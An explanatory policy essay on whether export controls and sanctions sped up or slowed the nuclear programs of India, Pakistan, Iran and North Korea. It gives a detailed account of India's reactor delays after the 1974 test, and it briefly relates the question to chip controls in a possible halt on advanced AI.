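# Whether technology denial accelerated the nuclear programs of India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

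## What technology was denied to the four countries, and by whom?

Technology denial is the refusal by supplier states to sell a country equipment, materials, fuel or know-how. Governments have used it to slow the spread of nuclear weapons since India's first nuclear explosion in May 1974. They applied it to India and Pakistan from the 1970s, and later to Iran and North Korea under orders from the UN Security Council. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, North Korea first tested one in 2006, and Iran came close to being able to build one. Some people conclude that denial backfired because states cut off from foreign supply built faster, learned to make everything at home and became more determined. The argument also matters for AI, because an international halt to advanced AI would probably depend on refusing to sell goods, especially chips, to governments that won't join.

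To judge the argument one has to know what the suppliers withheld. For long stretches it was less than the word "denial" suggests.

### Two routes to fissile material

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A country can use either separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

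A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, whether the operator wants electricity, research or a bomb. The plutonium stays in the dangerously radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant can't use its plutonium, so suppliers have been far more willing to provide reactors than reprocessing plants.

The other route, uranium enrichment, needs no reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators link many in a cascade.

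Civil industry uses all of this equipment. In the 1970s Japan, Spain and Switzerland were sending used fuel away for reprocessing so that they could burn the plutonium in power reactors. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. It is also hard to talk a government out of such a plant on grounds of cost. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enrichment at home cost three times the market price, nuclear power would cost less than 10 percent more, a modest premium for a secure fuel supply.

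India's 1974 test came out of this overlap. Canada had supplied a research reactor without safeguards, the inspections and accounting carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because the deal predated the agency. The United States had supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. India separated the plutonium itself and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada's agreement may have permitted such an explosion, according to Hibbs (2024) in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. The American agreement did not. Four years before the test, the State Department had told its embassy in India that such a device would amount to a weapon. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents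 Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, set different rules for two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards, and in return could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article III.2, members exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make or process it, may sell to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material.

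India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Indian and Pakistani officials objected that it discriminated in favour of rich states that already had the technology, though Hibbs attributes their refusal to national security. The treaty would have let China, India's rival, keep its bomb while barring India from having one. Charles William Maynes, an American diplomat in the 1960s, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that the US government never settled whether it could promise India protection from China.

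North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and then withdrew in 2003. Iran is still a member but may soon leave. Its MPs were debating withdrawal by 13 November, when Euronews published *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the Russian Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had promised to pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decides.

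India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke no treaty promise by building a bomb, and other states could do little more than refuse to trade with them or cut their aid. Iran and North Korea had joined, so the IAEA could check whether they met their obligations, and the Security Council could act when they breached them.

### The suppliers' first lists, 1971 to 1978

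Article III.2 left "specially designed" equipment undefined. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to define it. The Zangger Committee drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment, so called because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to use the item, or anything made with it, in a nuclear explosive. It also had to let the IAEA inspect both, and could re-export the item only on the same terms (Zangger Committee 2026). Eight governments, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, put the list into effect with letters dated 22 August 1974, three months after India's test.

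The list did not ban any exports. A buyer who accepted inspectors at an imported plant could still run a home-built plant next door without inspections. France, a major exporter, did not want to join the committee because its authority came from the treaty, which France had not signed.

Kissinger therefore tried again outside the treaty. He invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to a small, discreet meeting rather than a large public conference. These talks, secret at first and nicknamed the London Club, grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Stewart (2025) reconstructs the talks from British archives in *Finally a functional regime*. By November 1975 the seven countries had agreed that buyers must give a government-level assurance of no explosive use, physically protect the material, and ask the supplier before enriching uranium above 20 percent in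 an imported plant. Sellers would show "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, a much weaker commitment than a ban.

The main disagreement was over full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, not only the ones it had imported. This was the condition that would have constrained India and Pakistan. British officials estimated in 1975 that four of the seven governments wanted it and that two more would accept it if France did, but France refused. The group, which had grown to fifteen governments, published its guidelines in February 1978 without the requirement.

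The group then lapsed, holding no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. France feared that developing countries would see it as a cartel, and President Carter's administration had turned its attention to stopping reprocessing. France did cancel a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, as Carter's officials had badly wanted. Stewart writes that France told Pakistan of the decision in March 1977, but other accounts date the cancellation to 1978.

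The lapse left a second gap in the guidelines, which did not cover dual-use goods, ordinary industrial products that can also serve a nuclear program. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy such goods for an enrichment plant. Because the group was not meeting, British officials approached the other manufacturing countries one at a time, and even patchy controls took several years.

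### American law, 1976 to 1990

In 1976 the US Congress passed the Symington amendment, which barred most American economic and military aid to any country that delivered or received enrichment equipment without placing it under safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 applied similar restrictions to transfers of reprocessing equipment, and to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that exploded a nuclear device. Neither amendment stopped French or German firms from selling to Pakistan.

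Refusing to sell technology and punishing a government for its nuclear program may have different effects. When a supplier refuses to sell an item, the program's engineers have to find another seller, make it themselves or do without, whatever their government wants. A cut in aid or credit leaves the program's supplies alone and is meant to persuade the government that continuing isn't worth the consequences. A refusal could therefore slow a program without weakening the government's resolve, while a cut could do the reverse.

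Punishment also depends on a president willing to keep it up. Carter found Pakistan in breach of the Symington amendment in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and presidential waivers kept aid flowing from 1982 to 1990, according to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The Pressler amendment of 1985 set a stiffer test for Pakistan alone. Each year the president had to certify that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not certify this, and most economic and military aid stopped. Congress exempted most economic aid from the cutoff in 1995.

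President Clinton first applied the Glenn amendment in response to nuclear tests in May 1998, penalising India and then Pakistan within days of their explosions. By then the amendment covered arms sales, government credits and some export licences as well as aid. Rennack (2005) notes in *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* that it provided no way to end these penalties. Congress had to create one through legislation, starting in July 1998 with relief for farm exports, and President George W. Bush lifted the last of the test-related penalties in September 2001.

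Between these aid laws, Congress passed a law restricting sales, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports fourteen years before the NSG did. The clause, now codified as *Additional export criterion and procedures*, bars exports of reactors, fuel and sensitive technology to any state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects all its peaceful nuclear activities. Congress allowed a grace period of 18 to 24 months and let the president override the rule, subject to a 60-day review. A companion section ended exports to any such state that exploded a device after 10 March 1978. India's 1974 test therefore did not trigger that ban, but India still failed the safeguards condition because it had uninspected plants. The act bound only American exporters, so India could still seek suppliers in other countries.

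### The 1992 rules

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War revived the NSG. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and much of its effort had involved buying uncontrolled dual-use goods and using them to build trigger-list equipment. France was dropping its old objections in the same months, and it joined the treaty in August 1992.

In Warsaw that April, the group adopted the two measures it had left out in the 1970s. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of any significant new nuclear export to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, and it created a separate control list for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. When dual-use goods are exported for nuclear use, safeguards need cover only the facility that will use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Members also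 agreed to notify one another of refusals, so that they would be forewarned if a rejected buyer approached them.

Until 1992, NSG members could sell India and Pakistan whole reactors without breaking the group's rules, provided that the IAEA inspected those reactors. Some sales continued afterwards under the new rule's exceptions for existing contracts and for safety. According to Hibbs, Russia invoked safety to fuel an Indian power plant, and China cites pre-1992 agreements for the reactors it still builds in Pakistan. The guidelines are also voluntary, and in 2008 the members waived the full-scope condition for India.

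### Orders from the Security Council

These rules bound only the governments that adopted them, and the 1992 condition had little effect on Iran. As a treaty member, Iran had a full safeguards agreement, so Russia could build it a power reactor at Bushehr without breaching the guidelines. The United States instead put pressure on Russia. Its 2005 aid budget withheld 60 percent of the money for Russia's government until Russia ended its nuclear and missile help to Iran.

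In 2002, outsiders revealed an enrichment program that Iran had hidden from the IAEA for more than 15 years. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council, which in July 2006 demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment. That December, Resolution 1737 barred every UN member from supplying Iran with goods for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water, and froze the assets of people and firms involved in the program. It exempted light-water reactors, such as the one at Bushehr, and their fuel. Further resolutions up to 2010 added restrictions on arms and broader financial restrictions. The Council lifted the measures in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to restore them in September 2025, which Russia and China rejected as invalid.

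North Korea had been under an American embargo since 1950, but Japan and Western Europe traded with it for part of that time. Wertz (2020), in *Understanding U.S. and International Sanctions on North Korea*, traces how the UN measures grew. Resolution 1718, which followed the first nuclear test in 2006, banned military goods, dual-use items with a weapons application and luxuries. The Security Council mostly kept to that pattern until 2016 and 2017, when it targeted the whole economy. It banned nearly all of North Korea's main exports, banned sales to it of machinery, metals and vehicles, and capped its oil supplies at 4 million barrels of crude and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Individual governments are responsible for enforcement, and their effort varies widely.

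The table lists the main measures, with refusals to sell marked apart from punishment through aid, trade or finance.

| Country | Date | Measure | Item denied | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | After May 1974 | Canadian and US restrictions on nuclear trade | Nuclear equipment and materials; US reactor fuel suspended | Refusal |
| Pakistan | 1977–78 | French cancellation of a contract | Reprocessing plant | Refusal |
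| India, Pakistan | February 1978 | First NSG guidelines | Listed nuclear items, unless under safeguards | Refusal |
| India, Pakistan | March 1978 | US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | US reactors, fuel and sensitive technology, unless all sites are under safeguards | Refusal |
| Pakistan | 1979 | Symington amendment | Most US aid (waived 1982–90) | Punishment |
| Pakistan | October 1990 | Pressler amendment | Most US economic and military aid | Punishment |
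| India, Pakistan | April 1992 | NSG full-scope rule and dual-use list | New reactors and fuel from any member; dual-use goods for uninspected sites | Refusal |
| India, Pakistan | May 1998 | Glenn amendment | US aid, arms, credits, some export licences | Mostly punishment |
| North Korea | October 2006 | UN Resolution 1718 | Military and weapons-related dual-use goods; luxuries | Both |
| Iran | December 2006; lifted 2016; restored September 2025 | UN Resolution 1737 and successors | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water goods; later arms and finance | Both |
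| North Korea | 2016–17 | Further UN resolutions | Machinery, metals, vehicles, most oil products; most export income | Both |

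## What would show that denial made a weapons program faster?

People who say that denial backfired often conflate three claims. The first is that denial sped up the program, so the country reached a milestone, such as its first weapon's worth of fissile material or its first test, sooner than it would have with open trade. The second is that denial led to indigenization, the replacement of foreign supply by domestic production and skill. The third is that denial strengthened the government's resolve, its willingness to make sacrifices to continue. A country can make far more of its own equipment and care far more about finishing, yet still reach the milestone later than it would have with open trade.

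H. N. Sethna, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in *India's Atomic Energy Programme* (1979) that embargoes would cause "temporary delays" but would "strengthen and accelerate" the drive for self-sufficiency. He reported that imports fell from 45 percent of the first reactor at the Rajasthan power station to 30 percent of the second, 12 percent of the Madras station and about 9 percent of the Narora station. He did not claim that the power stations would be finished sooner, and he called self-reliance the "slower and harder path". Anil Kakodkar, a later head of the commission, looked back on the same period in *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds* (2024) and wrote that denial considerably delayed nuclear power but strengthened India's self-reliant effort. Both men were writing about civil nuclear power, not the speed of the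 weapons program, which needed far fewer plants.

Even the growth in home production may owe less to denial than Sethna's percentages suggest, because India had chosen self-reliance well before the embargoes. It finished its first reactor in 1956, importing only the fuel elements, and a reprocessing plant in 1964 without a foreign partner.

A program may also speed up after a denial because another supplier steps in. Arindam Goswami, an Indian policy analyst, argues in the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) that the American embargo of 1950 sped up China's rise as a competitor. The embargo pushed China towards the Soviet Union, which supplied 156 industrial projects along with blueprints and trained engineers, and China had nuclear weapons by 1964. If this account is right, it is evidence that one country's refusal can send a buyer to a better source. It is hardly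 evidence that going without technology makes a program faster, since the speed came from generous Soviet help. Goswami also writes in the essay that nuclear controls have slowed proliferation for decades. The two claims are compatible, because the paper behind the essay, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), says that success depends on suppliers acting together and on the target having no alternative partner.

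### How much harder would a country have to try?

A simple formula separates the harm that denial does to a program from the extra effort it may provoke:

Years left = work / (effort × productivity)

Work is what remains to be done before the milestone. Effort is the money, staff and political priority a government gives the program. Productivity is how much work each unit of effort completes in a year, and it falls when engineers have to wait for a part or learn to make it themselves.

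Suppose a program has 10 units of work left, and its effort and productivity are both set at 1, so it needs 10 years to finish. Denial then cuts its productivity by 40 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Effort | Productivity | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Denial, same effort | 1.00 | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| Denial, effort up 30 percent | 1.30 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
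| Denial, effort up 67 percent | 1.67 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Denial, effort doubled | 2.00 | 0.6 | 8.3 |

A government that raises its effort by 30 percent has plainly become more determined, and its factories are probably making things they used to import. Its program still finishes almost three years late. Denial speeds up this program only if it leads the government to raise its effort by more than 67 percent.

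The effort needed to break even rises faster than the loss of productivity. A 10 percent cut in productivity takes only 11 percent more effort to offset, but a 75 percent cut takes four times the original effort. Much therefore depends on how far denial cuts productivity, which varies with the technology and the decade. R. Scott Kemp, who co-wrote the centrifuge study by Wood and colleagues, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, export controls on centrifuge goods may cut productivity only modestly. That would make denial a weak policy, but it would not show that denial sped up any program.

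The case for backfire could be stronger if productivity recovers as a country learns, and it may even exceed its original level. Suppose denial cuts productivity from 1 to 0.6 for five years, after which it rises to 1.2 because domestic engineers understand the equipment better than if they had bought it. With effort unchanged, the program reaches its first milestone after 10.8 years, ten months later than it would have without denial. The next 10 units of work take only 8.3 years, so it reaches the second milestone ten months early. Denial could therefore delay a country's first bomb but still help it build an arsenal sooner.

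Denial can also change the amount of work. A country refused a reprocessing plant may turn to enrichment, which might be a shorter route. If the new route needs 7 units of work instead of 10, a program with the same 40 percent loss of productivity takes 11.7 years at the old effort and 9 years with 30 percent more. A faster program counts as backfire only if the refusal caused the switch, since a government already working on the shorter route would have taken it anyway.

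### Why the dates alone can't settle it

No one can observe the program that a country would have had without denial, so every estimate of denial's effect needs a substitute for that program. One option is a schedule drawn up before the cutoff, but engineers also miss schedules in countries under no embargo. Sethna gave a "high" estimate of 10,000 megawatts of Indian nuclear capacity by the end of the century. He made it after the embargoes had begun and warned in the same article that a shortage of capital might hold back construction, so a shortfall against his figure would not measure the damage done by foreign suppliers.

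Sometimes it isn't clear what "without denial" means. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who worked on India's 1974 test and later headed its Atomic Energy Commission, disputed the usual account that India's isolation began with that test. In a memoir described in The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self-reliance*, he wrote that the restrictions would have come anyway because India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chronology partly supports him, since the Zangger Committee began work on its export list in 1971. But if India had joined the treaty and kept its suppliers, it would also have promised not to build a bomb, so that scenario is not much use for judging how the same weapons program would have gone under open trade.

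Denial also tends to follow progress. Suppliers tighten their controls after a country tests a device or gets caught with a hidden plant, so the programs closest to success face the most denial. A researcher who simply compared countries would find that heavily restricted programs had advanced furthest, even if every restriction had slowed them. In 1995, India's preparations for nuclear tests prompted a threat of sanctions. Officials had scheduled the tests for 19 December, and the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, warned one of them that testing would bring the full penalties of the Glenn amendment, according to Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey*.

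A dangerous neighbour may both drive a government's weapons program and alarm its suppliers. Suppose the government in the table doubled its effort because a rival had tested a bomb, and denial began in the same year. The program finishes in 8.3 years instead of the planned 10, and observers conclude that denial backfired. But with doubled effort and no denial, it would have finished in 5 years, so denial delayed it by more than three years.

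*Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) estimated statistically which conditions made governments more likely to start a program and, later, to accelerate one. Having a nuclear-armed or nuclear-seeking rival was among the strongest influences on the decision to start. Acceleration depended much less on outside threats and more on domestic institutions. Governments with an independent nuclear agency were more likely to speed up, and those dominated by the military were less likely to. This weakens the case that a rival explains why a program sped up partway through, but it adds another alternative to denial, because a well-connected nuclear agency may get more funding whatever foreign suppliers do.

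Koch also separates a decision about pace from the stage that a program has reached. Leaders usually decide in secret, and the results take years to appear. She dates the start of Pakistan's weapons program to 1972, with decisions to speed it up in 1975 and 1977 and the first production of highly enriched uranium in 1983. Someone who looked only at the 1983 result might attribute it to the American aid cutoff of 1979, which came after both decisions. The 1983 date may be unreliable because it comes from A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, in a newspaper report of 30 May 1998, during the country's nuclear tests.

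Khan was not a neutral witness, and neither are most of the people who know these programs well. Scientists gain prestige from a story of success against the odds, and their governments gain if foreign suppliers believe that refusing to sell is pointless. In a 2019 lecture, Chidambaram called India's program "anti-fragile" and said that sanctions had left it unaffected, according to Eastern Mirror's *India doesn't need nuke tests again* (2019). But he also called the nuclear agreement with the United States crucial because it let India import uranium, which suggests that the restrictions had done some harm. His account is also hard to reconcile with Kakodkar's admission of considerable delay. Insiders can also have a reason to overstate the harm, since an embargo gives them an excuse when a power station is late.

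Comparing many countries helps with some of this. *The Right Tool* (2021), a statistical study of policies against proliferation, found that some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of backfiring, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for other influences on proliferation, so it deserves some weight as a warning about coercion. But a study of whether states pursue or abandon weapons doesn't measure how many years a given refusal added or removed, and statistical controls can't adjust for unrecorded secret decisions.

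### When the threat is enough

Denial can also affect whether a program begins. In *Shadow Wars of Weapons Acquisition*, Markovich and Setter (2014) use game theory to model how a country seeking a new weapon and an adversary trying to prevent it each choose based on what they expect the other to do. Their "arms denial" is much broader than a refusal to sell and includes diplomacy, interception of supplies, covert sabotage and military strikes. They find that denial can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. They also find that, under some conditions, the threat of denial is enough to make the country give up on acquiring the weapon.

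A much simpler calculation than theirs, using invented numbers, shows how both results can arise. Suppose a government values a bomb at 100 and expects the program to cost 30. If it thinks its adversary has a 50 percent chance of stopping the program, the expected value is 50, which is more than the cost, so it goes ahead. If it puts the chance at 80 percent, the expected value is only 20, so it never starts. The threat deters the government once it puts the chance of being stopped above 70 percent.

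The adversary must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose that a bomb in the other country's hands would do the adversary 60 units of harm, and that denial does it 20 through lost sales and quarrels with allies. If denial has a 50 percent chance of success, it prevents 30 units of harm on average, so the adversary acts. Denial can then persist without having deterred anyone, because it is sensible for the government to build and for the adversary to obstruct. If denial did the adversary 40 units of harm instead, it would rather do nothing. The government can work this out too, so it would not believe the threat.

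This calculation treats resolve as the value a government places on the bomb. If denial angers or frightens the government enough to raise that value, a threat that should have worked can fail. At an 80 percent chance of being stopped, the value would have to rise from 100 to above 150. So in this calculation a strong backlash could start a program, but mild resentment would not be enough.

Some historical evidence suggests that threats work best early. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examined countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that credible American threats deterred dependent states from starting programs after the late 1970s, but sanctions did not halt programs already under way. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all persisted, so they don't represent every country that faced such a threat.

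### What to look for in each country

The most useful dates are those of comparable milestones before and after the denial, and of any decisions to speed up. If the government decided to speed up before its suppliers cut it off, the cutoff didn't cause that decision. Fissile material is generally a better milestone than a first test, because a government can leave a finished device untested for political reasons. India, for example, scheduled tests for 1995 but didn't test again until 1998.

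A state's route to the bomb matters because of the shortcut described above. A switch from plutonium to enrichment is evidence that denial backfired if the state began enrichment after losing its plutonium supplier and then got a bomb sooner than it would have by the plutonium route. Enrichment work that began before the state lost its supplier is evidence against backfire.

Budgets and priority are the closest available measures of effort. Weapons budgets are usually secret, but researchers can look for evidence of staff numbers, direct access to the country's leader and protection from spending cuts. A large increase in effort soon after a refusal to supply technology, with no war or rival's test around the same time, would be good evidence that denial provoked it. A small increase could show greater resolve but still be far too small to make up for the delay that denial caused.

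Officials' statements are also evidence, and their timing matters. A statement made at the time, unlike a memoir, can't be influenced by knowledge of how the program turned out, but it may still be a bargaining move. Sethna made his prediction about embargoes in the IAEA's bulletin, where supplier governments' officials could read it. Minutes and budget requests that a government never meant foreigners to see are better evidence of how denial affected its plans.

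## Did the cutoff after the 1974 test slow India down?

India is a good case for measuring how much denial harms a civil nuclear industry, because its parliament investigated why its reactors were late. Before the test of May 1974, Indian firms made some reactor equipment, but the country's larger reactors depended on foreign partners. The plutonium for the test came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor supplied by Canada that had been running since 1960 (Centre for Air Power Studies, 2024). Canada had required India to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. According to Abraham and Ramana, this is one reason officials called the explosion peaceful.

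At the time of the 1974 test, India had two kinds of power reactor. Two reactors built with American help at Tarapur, near Bombay, had opened in 1969 and ran on imported enriched uranium. In Rajasthan, Canada was helping to build two that used natural uranium, which India could mine itself. These reactors need heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, because ordinary water absorbs too many of the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The first Rajasthan reactor had opened in December 1973, and the second was still under construction. India had also started building two more of the Canadian type near Madras, without a foreign partner.

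Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation immediately. The two governments began negotiating over the Rajasthan station in March 1975 and initialled an agreement a year later, but Canada broke off cooperation for good in May 1976, according to Sarkar (2022) in *Ploughshares and Swords*. The United States reacted mildly at first. In June 1974 India's aid donors pledged $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before. American supplies came into doubt in 1976, when campaigners sued to stop fuel exports to Tarapur, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required inspections that India would not accept.

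### How late were the reactors?

The table shows how long India's heavy-water reactors took, using dates from the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a parliamentary inquiry.

| Reactor | Construction began or government approved funds | Commercial operation | Years (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 1 | 1964 | December 1973 | 9 |
| Rajasthan 2 | 1967 | April 1981 | 14 |
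| Madras 1 | December 1967 | January 1984 | 16 |
| Madras 2 | May 1971 | March 1986 | 15 |
| Narora 1 | 1974 | January 1991 | 17 |
| Narora 2 | 1974 | July 1992 | 18 |
| Kakrapar 1 | July 1981 | May 1993 | 12 |
| Kakrapar 2 | July 1981 | September 1995 | 14 |

The two Rajasthan reactors had the same design and site, but the second lost its Canadian partner during construction and took about five years longer. Canada's withdrawal may not explain the whole difference, because the second reactor also had more Indian-made equipment, and India's Department of Atomic Energy said that local firms' inexperience had greatly affected deliveries. Both reactors also needed design changes after engineers found faults in the Canadian plant on which they were modelled.

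The Public Accounts Committee's *Madras Atomic Power Project* (1989), another parliamentary inquiry, provides better evidence. The first Madras reactor was due to start up in December 1973 but started up in July 1983, more than nine years late. By November 1973, six months before the test, the department had postponed the date to June 1976. So the cutoff did not cause roughly the first two and a half years of the delay. Before the test, the second reactor's date had also slipped by two and a half years.

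The department divided the first reactor's delay by cause:

| Cause | Share of delay | Connection with the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Late end shields, which close the ends of the reactor vessel | 30% | None reported; an Indian firm had promised them for May 1972 |
| Shortage of heavy water | 20% | Indirect; Indian plants were late, and imports were hard to get |
| Remaining instruments and design changes | 18% | Possibly indirect; engineers made changes while waiting for heavy water |
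| Civil works | 10% | None reported |
| Late coolant tubes | 9% | None reported |
| Late standby coolers | 8% | Direct; Canada refused to work on parts for them |
| Final work before start-up | 5% | None reported |

Canada's embargo delayed the coolers by nine and a half months. A French firm had forged large metal plates for them, and a Canadian firm was going to finish the plates. Because of the embargo, the department had them sent to India instead. Only two organisations there had suitable machines, and the one that took the job was already busy.

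The cutoff's effect on heavy water supply is harder to judge. Each Madras reactor needed about 230 tonnes to start. In 1972 planners expected four new Indian plants to open by 1973–74 and to produce more than enough by 1979, but the plants opened between 1978 and 1986. The department blamed unsteady electricity and the difficulty of scaling up from a pilot plant. Those were domestic failures, but with open trade India might have bought the heavy water abroad. The wait for heavy water also gave engineers time to make design changes they would otherwise have left until after start-up.

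The embargo delayed the first Madras reactor by less than a year if only the coolers are counted. If all the time lost to heavy water and the design changes is included, the delay was about four and a half years. That figure is probably too high, because India was short of foreign currency and might not have bought the heavy water even if it could have. For the second reactor, the department attributed 84 percent of the delay to end shields and coolant tubes from Indian manufacturers. Heavy water and the remaining work accounted for only about 16 months.

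When the department explained the delays to auditors in 1987, it listed the embargo first among the causes. In its own detailed breakdown, however, it mostly blamed Indian planning and manufacturing, which is more convincing coming from a department that gave the embargo such prominence. The committee found the department's excuses unconvincing and concluded that it had begun work without proper preparation.

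### Other suppliers

India could also find other sellers. In June 1976, a month after Canada ended nuclear cooperation, India signed a contract for 200 tons of Soviet heavy water. The shipment arrived that December, but the Soviet Union asked for IAEA safeguards and a promise not to use the resulting material in any explosive. For the Madras power station, the Department of Atomic Energy bought some forgings and pumps in Europe after Indian firms had failed to make them.

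Tarapur was more vulnerable, since India had built the station around imported enriched uranium. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply its fuel until 1993. After the 1978 act, American officials made full-scope safeguards a condition of further supply. Indian officials replied that the United States couldn't change a contract it had signed. President Carter overrode the act in June 1980 to send two more shipments, but Congress delayed them.

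The United States had spent four years demanding full-scope safeguards in return for supplying Tarapur's fuel. The Reagan administration settled the dispute in July 1982 by letting France take over as supplier. The French agreement required India to use the fuel peacefully but didn't require it to open its other sites to inspectors.

### Ten thousand megawatts by 2000

In 1984 the Department of Atomic Energy planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. This meant building twelve 220-megawatt reactors and ten 500-megawatt reactors beyond those already under way, according to the Parliament of India (1995). At the end of 2000 India had 14 reactors totaling 2,720 megawatts, little more than a quarter of the target.

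When asked in 2001 why growth had been so slow, the department cited foreign controls on technology and equipment, as well as a lack of money. The lack of money seems to have mattered more to the 1984 plan. The department had meant to start twelve small reactors and six large ones during the five-year plan that began in 1985, but its initial allocation of 14.1 billion rupees allowed it to approve full funding for only four small reactors and partial funding for two large ones. The Indian Express' *Atomic energy dept lets Rs 16,000 cr project go haywire* (1999) reported that the government's auditor blamed faulty planning as well as the shortage of funds. Business Line's *Atomic Energy 'Profile' flayed* (1999) reported that by March 1998 the department had spent almost 53 billion rupees on the plan, which had not yet produced any electricity.

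India was also missing its nuclear power targets before the cutoff. In 1954 its planners proposed 8,000 megawatts by 1980–81. In 1968, six years before the test, they cut the target to 2,700 megawatts by 1978–79, but India had 640 by then.

From the early 1970s to the late 1980s, the Planning Commission gave nuclear power less than the department requested, and the department spent less than it received. Denial lowered the productivity of India's power program, and the government didn't respond with extra money to make up for the loss.

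India then ran short of uranium in the 2000s. Its known reserves could support about 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors, far more than it had built, so the problem was too little mining. Anil Kakodkar, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 2007 that the shortage would not have arisen if India had pursued its mining projects with the spirit it brought to its first uranium mine, according to Frontline's *Fuel crisis*. Most countries would have made up the shortfall by buying uranium abroad, but the NSG's rules prevented India from doing so for reactors outside safeguards. As with heavy water, denial did the most harm where Indian production had already fallen short.

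### Why did India wait 24 years to test again?

The cutoff could not have delayed India's first bomb material, because India had already separated enough plutonium for the 1974 explosion. India also kept the CIRUS reactor. It opened a second reprocessing plant in 1977, and in 1985 it started up Dhruva, a new research reactor near Bombay that became the country's largest source of weapon-grade plutonium. The cutoff might, however, have delayed further testing and a usable arsenal.

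India came close to testing again in the early 1980s. Preparations at the Pokhran test site began in February 1981, partly in response to Pakistan's enrichment work, and Indian scientists wanted to try smaller devices. In May 1982 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior American diplomat, asked India's foreign secretary what his country was doing at Pokhran. That month Prime Minister Indira Gandhi publicly indicated that no test was coming, and in July she and Reagan announced the arrangement for Tarapur's fuel.

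Sarkar infers that the two governments had an unwritten bargain, fuel in return for no test, but concedes that the documents contain little evidence of it. If so, withholding the fuel had given the United States something to trade for India's restraint. India prepared another test in 1995 and again held back, after the American warning about sanctions described earlier. It did not test again until May 1998.

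Technology denial had little to do with India's slow progress, according to Kampani (2014) in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*. France sold India Mirage 2000 aircraft that could carry a nuclear bomb, and American intelligence reported in the 1980s that India was getting around export controls. Kampani instead blames secrecy. Indian leaders feared that foreign governments would force them to give up their weapons if the work became known, so they confined it to a tiny group of scientists and officials. They never asked the air force to prepare the Mirage for nuclear missions. As a result, India had no reliable means of delivery until 1994–95 and no operational weapons until 1999, according to Kampani's *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*.

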